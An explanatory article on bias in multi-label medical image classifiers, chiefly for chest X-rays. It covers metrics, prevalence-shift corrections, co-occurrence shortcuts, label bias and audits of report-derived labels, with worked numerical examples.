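# Bias in multi-label medical image classification: its sources, and how clinicians and engineers have tried to correct it

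## Multi-label image classifiers and what bias in them means

A multi-label image classifier is a program that reads one medical image and gives a separate probability for every item on a fixed list of findings. A finding can be an abnormality such as fluid around the lung, a device such as a chest drain, or the absence of disease. Several findings can apply to the same image, whereas in the more familiar kind of classification the program picks only one category. Chest X-rays are the standard example. A single X-ray of a patient with heart failure may show an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them.

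Researchers have trained such classifiers on very large hospital archives since about 2017, and for many findings the classifiers now rank sick patients above healthy ones quite reliably. But their errors are unevenly distributed. This is usually called "bias", though engineers and radiologists often mean different things by the word.

### From one image to many answers

The first part of the program, the encoder, is a neural network that turns the pixels into a long list of numbers summarising the image. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, run two encoders side by side, one suited to local texture and one to relations between distant parts of the image, and join their outputs. A final layer then multiplies this list by one set of weights per finding and adds a constant,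 which gives one raw score per finding, called a logit (their model has fifteen). The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Each finding has its own weights in the final layer, but all findings share everything before it.

Suppose a hypothetical chest X-ray is checked for three findings: pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), pneumonia, and pneumothorax (air in that space). The patient has an effusion and pneumonia but no pneumothorax. A label is the recorded answer for one finding in one image, so this X-ray's labels are 1, 1 and 0.

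| Finding | Label | Logit | Probability | Loss | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.5 | yes |
| Pneumonia | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.3 | yes |
| Pneumothorax | 0 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | no |

The three probabilities can add up to 1.31 because each is the probability of a separate finding. A classifier built to choose a single category would force them to sum to 1, and with these logits it would give pneumonia less than 0.08 because the effusion is so obvious.

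The loss column shows how training works. For a finding that is present the loss is $-\ln p$, and for one that is absent it is $-\ln(1-p)$, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Binary cross-entropy adds these up over the findings:

$$L=-\sum_{c}\left[y_c\ln p_c+(1-y_c)\ln(1-p_c)\right]$$

The total here is 1.15, most of it from pneumonia. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote the loss in this form in *CheXpert*, with a term that drops any finding whose label is uncertain. Each training step pushes every logit in proportion to the gap between label and probability. In the example, the gaps are 0.62 upwards for pneumonia, 0.12 upwards for effusion and 0.05 downwards for pneumothorax. The pushes pass back through the final layer into the shared encoder. Over a whole dataset, a finding with 20,000 positive images supplies a hundred times as many upward pushes as one with 200,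 so it has more influence on what the encoder learns.

The last step is to set a threshold for each finding. Yao, Poblenz and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Diagnose from Scratch by Exploiting Dependencies among Labels*, describe the default of 0.5 for every finding, which would have missed the pneumonia above. Almughamisi and colleagues instead tune one threshold per finding on a validation set and keep it fixed for the test. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to choosing a threshold to maximise a statistic and argue that it should follow from the medical consequences. In their example of surgery for ovarian tumours, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated.

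Summing the losses treats each finding as a separate yes-or-no problem. Formally, it assumes that, given the image, knowing one label adds no information about another. Yao and colleagues thought this too restrictive and built a version that predicts the findings in sequence, using each prediction as an input to the next. It scored better than their independent version, but the independent version had also beaten the best published result by a wide margin. Nine years later, Almughamisi and colleagues still used independent sigmoids.

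### Why chest X-rays, and which ones

Chest X-rays dominate this research partly because they are so common and partly because each one comes with a written report. Yao and colleagues put them at nearly 45% of all radiological studies. Labelling medical images by hand takes a physician, so researchers can't use the crowd-sourcing that produced the large collections of everyday photographs. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) instead used software to search the reports for disease names and discard negated and uncertain mentions. This produces report-derived labels, which are assigned without anyone looking at the image again.

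Most later work uses four public collections. ChestX-ray14 is the expanded version of Wang and colleagues' dataset, and CheXpert came from Stanford. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released the labelled form of MIMIC-CXR in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) added a Spanish collection with a far longer list of findings in *PadChest*.

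| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Findings | Who or what labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (Wang and colleagues) | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 1992–2015 (stated for the first release, ChestX-ray8) | 112,120 | 14 | Text-mining software, from reports |
| CheXpert (Irvin and colleagues) | Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 14 | Rule-based software, from reports |
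| MIMIC-CXR (Johnson and colleagues) | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 14 | Two rule-based programs, from reports |
| PadChest (Bustos and colleagues) | San Juan Hospital, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | 174, plus 19 diagnoses | Physicians for 27,593 reports, a neural network for the other 82,338 |

The two American lists both have 14 labels, but not all the same ones. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share a list that includes "support devices" and "no finding", while ChestX-ray14 has hernia, fibrosis and emphysema. Researchers later relabelled MIMIC-CXR with 26 and then 40 categories for competitions on rare findings, according to *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025). The collections are old but still in use. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), for example, draws on the three American ones.

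All of these datasets have a long tail, meaning a few common findings and many rare ones. In ChestX-ray14, infiltration appears in 19,871 images and hernia in 227. Findings also often occur together. Of the 13,307 images with an effusion, 9,348 have at least one other finding from the list. Prevalence, the share of images or examinations that show a finding, varies considerably between hospitals. Pneumonia is positive in 1.2% of the images in ChestX-ray14, 2.4% of the studies in CheXpert and 6.9% of those in MIMIC-CXR. Some of this variation comes from the patients and some from the labelling rules, since CheXpert's software marked a further 8.3% of studies as uncertain for pneumonia.

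Other kinds of imaging have fewer such collections. RFMiD and ODIR-5K contain retinal photographs with several possible diseases per eye or patient, and CT-RATE contains chest CT scans with labels derived from reports. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* tested software on 16 findings at once in 229 CT examinations of the chest and abdomen. The least common finding, urinary stones, was present in 9.6% of cases, so the set provides no information about rare findings.

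### Measuring the answers

Three measures describe a classifier's performance at a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the finding. Of the three, only precision depends on prevalence, and it can be considerably lower when a finding is rare.

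Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays and 100 of them, or 1%, show a pneumothorax. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of those 100. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Of the 585 X-rays it flags, 90 show a pneumothorax, so its precision is about 15%. If half the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 95%.

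AUROC does not reflect this difference. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it, which equals the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. Connecting the operating point above to the plot's bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines already gives an area of 0.925, whether prevalence is 1% or 50%. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a cleared commercial product for spotting unsuspected clots in the lung arteries. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%, but where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alerts are false.

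*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* provides a less clear-cut example from emergency-department X-rays. Fractures had a prevalence of 1.28%, and the software reached an AUROC of 0.99 for them, yet only 16% of the fractures it marked as doubtful were real. Rarity cannot fully explain this, because lung opacities were eleven times as common and only 17% of the doubtful ones were real. Half of the doubtful nodules were real.

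Average precision is a classifier's precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity, which is also called recall. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Mean average precision (mAP) is its average over findings. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* points out that a classifier guessing at random scores an average precision equal to the prevalence. A score of 0.30 is therefore excellent for a rare finding such as hernia but poor for one present in a quarter of images. Pneumonia scores from ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR also can't be compared directly, because the prevalence of pneumonia differs between the two datasets.

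Which of the two summaries suits rare findings is in dispute. Klontzas and colleagues call AUROC potentially misleading at low prevalence and recommend the precision-recall area. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC measures ranking, does so correctly at any prevalence, and never promised anything about false alarms; it is AUPRC, they argue, that lacks a clear interpretation. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two differ. Let $t$ be the score of a random image that has the finding, $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ the share of images without it that score above $t$, and $P(f>t)$ the share of all images above $t$. Then

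$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FPR}(t)],\qquad \mathrm{AUPRC}=1-P(y=0)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(f>t)}\right]$$

AUROC counts all false alarms equally. AUPRC divides the weight of each false alarm by the share of images flagged at that threshold, which is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count most. Whether that is desirable depends on how the hospital will use the ranking, and the rarity of a finding alone doesn't decide it. Neither number is enough to estimate how many false alarms a ward will get, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) argues for endoscopy. That estimate requires the precision at the threshold in use and at the local prevalence.

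AUROC and AUPRC also do not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all images to which a well-calibrated classifier gives a pneumonia probability of 0.38, about 38% show pneumonia. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would not change AUROC or AUPRC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but no patient would then reach a sensible threshold.

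### Four things called bias

In statistics, bias is the systematic part of a model's error, as opposed to the part that varies with the training sample. Medical imaging papers mostly use the word more narrowly, in at least four senses.

To engineers, one meaning of bias is worse performance on rare findings. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls this imbalanced distribution and treats it as one of two sources of bias in multi-label classification. Some findings are just hard to see, though, so it is easy to blame rarity too often. In the original ChestX-ray8 experiments of Wang and colleagues, pneumonia was present in under 1% of images and reached an AUROC of only 0.63. Giving positive labels more weight in the loss had raised it from 0.52, so rarity probably did lower performance. But masses did worse still (0.56) with 6,046 images, while enlarged hearts reached 0.81 with 1,010.

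The other source of bias that Shi and colleagues identify is label co-occurrence, which leads a classifier to rely on one finding to predict another. The probability of 0.38 for pneumonia in the invented X-ray might come from a shadow in the lung or from the effusion, because pneumonia and effusion often appear together. The output looks the same either way. A classifier can also rely on something that isn't a disease, which is usually called a shortcut. Bustos and colleagues warn that tubes and catheters can act as shortcuts. Yao and colleagues, however, set out to exploit dependencies between findings. An enlarged heart may point to left-sided heart failure, which often causes fluid in the lungs, and a radiologist would use that connection too. Both positions seem right, because relying on co-occurrence helps when findings appear together as usual but produces errors in a patient who has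 one without the other.

By bias, radiologists more often mean worse results at other sites. *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (2025), a review by an international group of radiologists, traces this to differences in equipment, protocols and standards between hospitals. This is a form of domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Bustos and colleagues give the example of X-rays taken with the beam passing from front to back, as it does with bedridden patients. The heart casts a larger shadow in these images, so a classifier trained mainly on standing patients can report an enlarged heart that isn't there. A model that Almughamisi and colleagues trained on Vietnamese X-rays averages an AUROC of 0.95 on images from the same source, 0.91 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.85 on CheXpert, though different labelling rules may explain part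 of the drop.

The same review also uses "bias" to mean worse results for patients of some races, sexes, ages or incomes, a problem fairness researchers study too. It attributes these results to training sets in which some groups are scarce. It lists the people who assign labels as another source of bias, whereas Shi and colleagues think label noise matters less in medicine than elsewhere, because the labels come from physicians' diagnoses and reports.

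A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects its final classifier by the highest AUPRC on validation data because many abnormalities are rare. McDermott and colleagues proved that when a finding is sufficiently rarer in one patient group than in another, and the scores for the group where it is rare are well calibrated, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost always be within the group where the finding is common. They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while picking by AUPRC improved it within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group. On four real datasets, all tabular rather than image data, the effect appeared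 where the groups' prevalences were far apart and was mixed where they were close.

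## What probability theory predicts

A classifier can make the best possible use of its training data and still be biased at another hospital. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this dataset bias, because even a "perfect" model with no error on the training data would reproduce it. For every image, this model outputs the exact share of similar images in the training population that carry the label. Real networks fall short of this ideal, but it is simple enough to calculate with, and more data from the same source will not remove its errors.

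### How one finding becomes evidence for another

Suppose two findings, A and B, each appear in 10% of a hospital's images, and half of the images with A also show B. Out of 1,000 images, 50 show both findings, 50 show only A, 50 show only B and 850 show neither. When B is clearly present, a classifier should therefore start from a probability of 0.50 for A, since 50 of the 100 images with B also show A. When B is absent, it should start from 0.056, since only 50 of the other 900 images show A.

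Now suppose that an image contains a faint shadow that is twice as common in patients with A as in patients without it, whether or not they have B. This factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the starting odds, where odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{shadow},B)}{P(\text{not }A\mid \text{shadow},B)}=2\times\frac{P(A\mid B)}{P(\text{not }A\mid B)}$$

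The odds rise from 1 to 2 (a probability of 0.67) when B is present, and from 0.059 to 0.12 (a probability of 0.11) when B is absent. At a hospital where A and B are just as common but independent, the probability starts at 0.10 and should rise to 0.18, whether or not B is present.

| Evidence for A in the image | Training hospital, B present | Training hospital, B absent | Hospital where A and B are independent |
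|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (likelihood ratio 2) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Strong (likelihood ratio 100) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

If the hospital with independent findings uses this classifier with a threshold of 0.15, it will flag every ambiguous image with B and none without it, even though all of these patients have the same chance of A. Strong evidence in an image mostly outweighs this effect, so the errors are concentrated in difficult images, where a second opinion is most useful.

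The classifier's reliance on B is not a training error, because 67% of the ambiguous images with B at the training hospital do show A, and a classifier that ignored B would do worse there. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for two yes-or-no labels that depend on separate features. Whenever the labels are correlated, the best possible classifier for one gives some weight to the features of the other. Even when the labels are uncorrelated, a classifier trained on a small dataset gives those features some weight because of noise.

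Hu and colleagues argue that training all findings together makes the problem more likely, because the shared encoder has to keep the features of B to report B, and A's part of the final layer can then use them. Summing a separate loss for each finding does not prevent this. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training* (2024) describes networks that learn co-occurrence through their shared features even though the loss has no term for it.

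### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Precision falls as prevalence falls, so a probability that is right at one hospital can be wrong at another, even when the classifier considers only one finding. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients who have a finding and 10% of those who don't. Where prevalence is 10%, it flags 90 patients with the finding and 90 without it in every 1,000, so a flagged patient has a 0.50 probability of having it. Where prevalence is 1%, it flags 9 with the finding and 99 without it, so the probability is 9/108, or about 0.08.

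The general correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of new to old prior odds. With $\pi$ for prevalence,

$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{original odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use Bayes' rule to derive the correction for a change in prevalence, which multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. If prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the factor is (1/99)/(1/9), or 1/11, so a predicted probability of 0.50 (odds of 1) becomes 0.083 (odds of 1/11). The correction leaves AUROC unchanged, but a hospital that uses the uncorrected outputs would need a threshold of 0.92 to act at a true probability of 0.50.

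The correction assumes that the finding looks the same in both places. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses the term prevalence shift only for this case. It uses manifestation shift when the disease itself looks different, and acquisition shift when the scanner or protocol differs. If one hospital sees effusions early, while they are small, a given shadow is not the same evidence there, and multiplying all the odds by one factor cannot correct for that.

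Whether labels taken from radiology reports need this correction depends on what they record. If a label records only what a radiologist saw, the same picture should get the same label at any hospital, and no correction is needed. If it records a disease that doctors also established in other ways, the correction applies. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's conclusions may rest partly on blood tests and other results, so these labels can be a mixture of the two kinds. In the samples studied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), "no finding" applied to 9% of the CheXpert images and 31% of those from MIMIC-CXR. For a model moved from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, the formula would raise a "no finding" probability from 0.50 to 0.82, which is right only if "no finding" means the same thing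 in both collections.

The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) notes that modern networks do not supply them. If a network outputs 0.75 when the true probability is 0.50, its odds are three times too high both before and after the correction, so the corrected probability is 0.21 instead of 0.08.

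Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the whole procedure on 30 medical tasks, each of which assigns an image to one category. They trained networks and then drew test sets in which the most common category was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Miscalibration generally grew with the imbalance. The popular remedy of dividing all the logits by a single number did not help enough. Adding a constant for each category, fitted with weights for the expected prevalences, kept miscalibration close to zero and cut the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. But the test sets were subsamples of the same collections, so the experiment could not test the assumption most likely to fail, that images within each category look the same in the new setting. Of 53 papers that used these datasets, Godau and colleagues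 found only one that mentioned recalibration.

A hospital often does not know the prevalence of a disease among its patients. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports that it can be estimated reliably from data. One method, which Alexandari and colleagues recommend using once the classifier has been carefully calibrated, works on unlabelled images. It averages the classifier's probabilities over the new images to get a first estimate of prevalence, uses that estimate to correct each probability, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the example above, where the true prevalence is 1%, the first estimate is 6.5% and later ones fall towards 1%.

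This method can fail badly if the scanner has also changed. Suppose the new machine's images raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to just over 17%. The classifier then flags 9 patients with the finding and 171 without it, for the same total of 180 as at the training hospital. The method therefore still estimates prevalence at 10% and leaves the probability at 0.50, although the correct value is 9/180, or 0.05. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) identifies this ambiguity as a central difficulty and proposes a way to distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in the images.

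The same logic extends to pairs of findings. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) take the probability of each combination of a label and a second attribute, divide it by the combination's frequency in the training data, and multiply it by the combination's frequency at the new site. They then rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example with A and B, an ambiguous image with B has a probability of 0.67 for "A and B" and 0.33 for "B without A". Each of these two combinations makes up 5% of the training images, but at the hospital where the findings are independent, they make up 1% and 9%. The calculation gives A the correct probability, 0.18.

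This method assumes that the link between the two findings may change, but that the way images look for each combination of them does not. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes an equivalent case, in which a disease becomes more common in some age groups but its symptoms at a given age stay the same. The method is hard to apply to a long list of findings because independent sigmoids do not give probabilities for combinations, and 14 findings have 16,384 possible combinations, many of which appear in no training image.

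### Why repeating rare images leaves co-occurrence in place

Engineers often deal with a rare finding by showing the network images of it more often. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, of which 20 show a rare finding R, 200 show a common finding C, and 12 show both. Repeating each R image ten times has the following effect.

| | Original images | Each R image used ten times |
|---|---|---|
| R and C | 12 | 120 |
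| R only | 8 | 80 |
| C only | 188 | 188 |
| Neither | 792 | 792 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| Share with R | 2% | 17% |
| Share with C | 20% | 26% |
| Odds ratio between R and C | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of R among images with C by the odds of R among images without C. Repeating the images with R multiplies both odds by ten, so their ratio stays at 6.3. The network trains on more examples of R, but C is as strongly associated with R as before. C, already common, also becomes more common. The repetition also creates a prevalence shift, which Castro and colleagues warn of for class re-balancing in general. After this training, an output of 0.50 for R corresponds to a probability of about 0.09 in the original images.

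Wu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets*, analysed a popular alternative, in which the program first picks a category at random and then picks an image from it. If there are $K$ categories, $n_j$ images in category $j$, and $n_{i\cap j}$ images in both $i$ and $j$, the share of draws that contain category $i$ is

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\frac{n_{i\cap j}}{n_j}$$

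With R, C and "neither" as the three categories, R appears in 35% of the draws and C in 53%. The sampling was meant to produce an even split, but C is now much more over-represented than under simple repetition. The odds ratio falls to about 1.8, but only because of the particular numbers in this dataset. Wu and colleagues note that such sampling can increase the imbalance between categories, so they reweight the loss to compensate. *Hierarchical Knowledge Guided Learning for Real-world Retinal Diseases Recognition* (2021) describes the same side effect in retinal photographs and tries to avoid sampling images that carry many labels.

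To remove the association entirely, the program would have to use images of R without C more often than images of R with C. If it uses the twelve images with both findings ten times each, it has to use the eight with R alone about 63 times each, and a network can memorise eight images. The opposite approach, which Sun and colleagues describe as a common baseline, discards images until all four combinations are equally frequent, which would leave 32 of the 1,000. Neither approach is attractive, because the dataset has too few patients who have R without C.

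### Label errors that fall on one group

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, distinguish label noise from label bias, in which the errors depend systematically on the patient group or on how the labels were made. Label bias distorts both the classifier's training and the test that should reveal the problem.

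Take two equally large patient groups, one with correct labels and one in which a quarter of the ill patients carry the label "healthy". Suppose that an image shows disease with a true probability of 0.60. The training data support an answer of 0.60 for a patient from the correctly labelled group but only 0.45 for one from the mislabelled group. Whether the classifier can give different answers depends on whether it can recognise the group from the image. Jones and Glocker write this as

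$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the label, $x$ the image and $a$ the group. If the image reveals the group, $p(a\mid x)$ is close to 1 for one group, and a threshold of 0.5 catches the patient from the correctly labelled group and misses the other. If the image contains no trace of the group, both patients get the average, 0.525, and the threshold catches both. The correct labels of one group then partly protect the other.

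Jones and Glocker tested this prediction by mislabelling a random 25% of the ill patients in one group, for eleven pairings of a dataset with age, sex, race or skin type. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a separate classifier recognised the group with an AUROC below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy tended to fall, mostly for the mislabelled group. All six chest X-ray pairings were above 0.9, whereas sex was hard to recognise in one set of retinal photographs (AUROC 0.64). Chest X-rays therefore seem unusually prone to this kind of error. However, the "clean" labels for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR came from reports and contain errors of their own.

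The effect on testing is less obvious. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, and in the mislabelled group the 50 ill patients with the faintest signs are labelled "healthy". A fair classifier flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both groups. A classifier that has learned the labelling error flags those 50 patients at the same 10% rate as healthy ones, so it flags only 5 of them.

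| Classifier, in the mislabelled group | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 90% | 10% | 14.7% |
| Copies the labelling error | 70% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the correctly labelled group, both classifiers measure 90% and 10%. In the mislabelled group, the fair one appears to raise too many false alarms because it correctly flags 45 ill patients who were wrongly labelled healthy. The unfair one appears perfectly fair, even though it misses 30% of the ill patients in that group. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, raised this objection to a well-known study of chest X-ray classifiers, which drew its test images at random from the same collections as its training images. They argued that the test could not show whether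 the classifiers were fair. In their view, resampling, reweighting or new thresholds can correct for differences in prevalence between groups, but relabelling the images is the only dependable remedy for biased labels.

### Which associations a classifier should use

The calculation for A and B gives the same answer regardless of why they co-occur, but the usefulness of that answer depends on the reason. A causal diagram can show the reason, using arrows that run from cause to effect.

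| Source of the association | Diagram | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | enlarged heart ← heart failure → fluid in the lungs | In patients who have one finding for another reason |
| Treatment | pneumothorax → chest drain | In patients whom nobody has treated yet |
| Referral | finding A → patient gets a scan ← finding B | Where doctors scan a different mix of patients |
| Data collection | frequency of the label ← hospital → look of the image | At any hospital outside the training data |

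Radiologists also use the association that arises through heart failure, and it will more or less hold at other hospitals. Sun and colleagues defend even associations that other researchers dismiss as "spurious". When an image is ambiguous, such an association provides prior information, and ignoring it makes the diagnosis worse as long as the association still holds.

The association between chest drains and pneumothorax is just as real, but a drain shows that someone has already found and treated the pneumothorax. The classifier is most useful for patients without a drain, and for them the missing drain lowers the predicted probability when it should make no difference. This error is easy to miss in an overall score on the hospital's archive, because the archive contains patients with and without drains.

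Referral can make two independent findings appear associated. Suppose that findings A and B are independent in a population of 1,000 people and each affects 10%, so that 10 people have both, 90 have only A, 90 have only B and 810 have neither. A clinic scans everyone with either finding but only a tenth of the rest. Its archive then holds 10 patients with both, 90 with only A, 90 with only B and 81 with neither. Among the 100 patients with B, 10% have A, compared with 53% of the 171 without B. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The best classifier for this archive treats B as strong evidence against A, and it would mislead anyone who used it to screen the whole population. Castro and colleagues describe a related selection effect in skin cancer data, where only lesions that already look suspicious get a biopsy and therefore a confirmed label.

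Pooling data from several hospitals has a similar effect. The odds of a positive pneumonia label are about six times as high in MIMIC-CXR as in ChestX-ray14. A network trained on both can use this difference if it can tell which collection an image came from. *When More is Less* (2023) found that a network could do this perfectly for these two collections from an 8-by-8-pixel patch at the centre of the image. An X-ray from a third hospital that resembles the MIMIC-CXR images would then get a higher pneumonia probability for no medical reason.

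Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, applied the same reasoning to patient groups. They call a dataset unbiased if features that reveal the group add nothing to the prediction once the features of the disease are known. A dataset can fail this condition because the disease is more common in one group, looks different in that group, or is labelled there by different rules. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives chest X-ray examples with sex as the attribute, such as a dataset in which a larger share of men than women are ill, and notes that each of these differences leads an ordinary classifier to rely on sex.

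A classifier should sometimes use an association in its training data. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a classifier that infers age from a brain scan is using sound information. By contrast, Jones and colleagues give an example in which unequal access to dermatology clinics makes skin cancer appear more common in some racial groups than it is. The data alone are not enough to distinguish the causal structures in each of their paired examples, so someone has to know how the data came about. Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased setting in which the classifier will be used and ask whether the association would still exist. For a classifier that relies on chest drains, that setting must contain only untreated patients.

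Jones and Glocker proved that if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, a method that hides group information cannot remove something the network would have used without losing information useful for predicting the label. An ordinary benchmark, made by randomly splitting one archive, therefore tends to reward reliance on the archive's associations, both good and bad. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal adjustment method for ChestX-ray14. Methods of this kind need to be tested on data in which the unwanted association has changed.

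A real association between findings can still mislead if someone counts it twice. A radiologist who sees B, and because of it already puts the probability of A at 0.50, might treat the classifier's output of 0.67 as new evidence. Against a prevalence of 10%, that output corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 18, which would raise the radiologist's estimate to 0.95. But most of that ratio comes from B, which the radiologist has already counted, so the correct probability is still 0.67.

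### How far real networks follow the theory

These calculations don't give the size of the effect in a real network, which depends on how many images are ambiguous, how strong the evidence in them is, and what the network has learned. The labels don't show either of the first two. A network may use an association less than the ideal classifier would. Glocker and colleagues stress that information about a patient's race can be present in the encoder's output without the final layer using it. A network may also use an association more, since an easy shortcut can keep it from learning the features of the disease at all, a risk that Sun and colleagues try to counter during training. In the example of A and B, the odds of A are 17 times as high with B as without it, and an ideal classifier would use that factor. Researchers have to measure the factor for a real network by changing one thing at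 a time and recording how the output changes.

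## Radiologists' audits of training labels

Radiologists have audited samples of the labels taken from radiology reports in the large public chest X-ray collections. Some reread the reports and others looked at the X-rays, and they rejected a large share of the labels they checked.

### How a report becomes a row of labels

Irvin and colleagues built the program that labelled CheXpert, which was also used to label MIMIC-CXR. The program searches the impression, the part of the report that summarises the main findings, for phrases on a list compiled by radiologists. It then uses rules about the sentence's grammar to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It tries some rules for uncertainty first, then the rules for negation, then more rules for uncertainty. Without this order, a negation rule triggered by "exclude" would, for example, mark "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as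 negative. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

Finally, the program combines the mentions of each finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. It stays blank if the report never mentions the finding. The program has no phrases for "No finding" and marks it positive when it has found no definite or possible disease in the report.

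In one example, a radiologist described old rib fractures and a diffuse pattern in the lungs that could come from infection or scarring. The radiologist also noted a normal heart outline and no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), effusion or pneumothorax. The resulting row of 14 labels has positives for lung opacity and fracture, an uncertain label for pneumonia, and four negatives. The other seven entries are blank, and CheXpert's published label counts include blanks among the negatives.

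To find out how often these steps fail, two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand. Irvin and colleagues scored the program by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Averaged over the findings, it scored 0.95 for noticing mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty. Negated pneumonia was among the harder cases, at 0.75. "No finding" also scored only 0.77, and *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) cites a score of 0.54 for the same label on MIMIC-CXR, taken from *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020). "No finding" is difficult because it inherits the errors of the other labels, so when the program misses a disease, it can label a sick patient's report "No finding".

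*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient with lymphoma and a fever who had an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist's whole conclusion was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the labeling software marked the image positive for pneumonia. Grammatically, "no" applies to "consolidation", and pneumonia is mentioned only as what a consolidation would suggest. Unless a rule connects the two, the software counts the mention of pneumonia as positive by default, which is probably what happened here. A second report in the paper has almost the same wording and the same wrong label.

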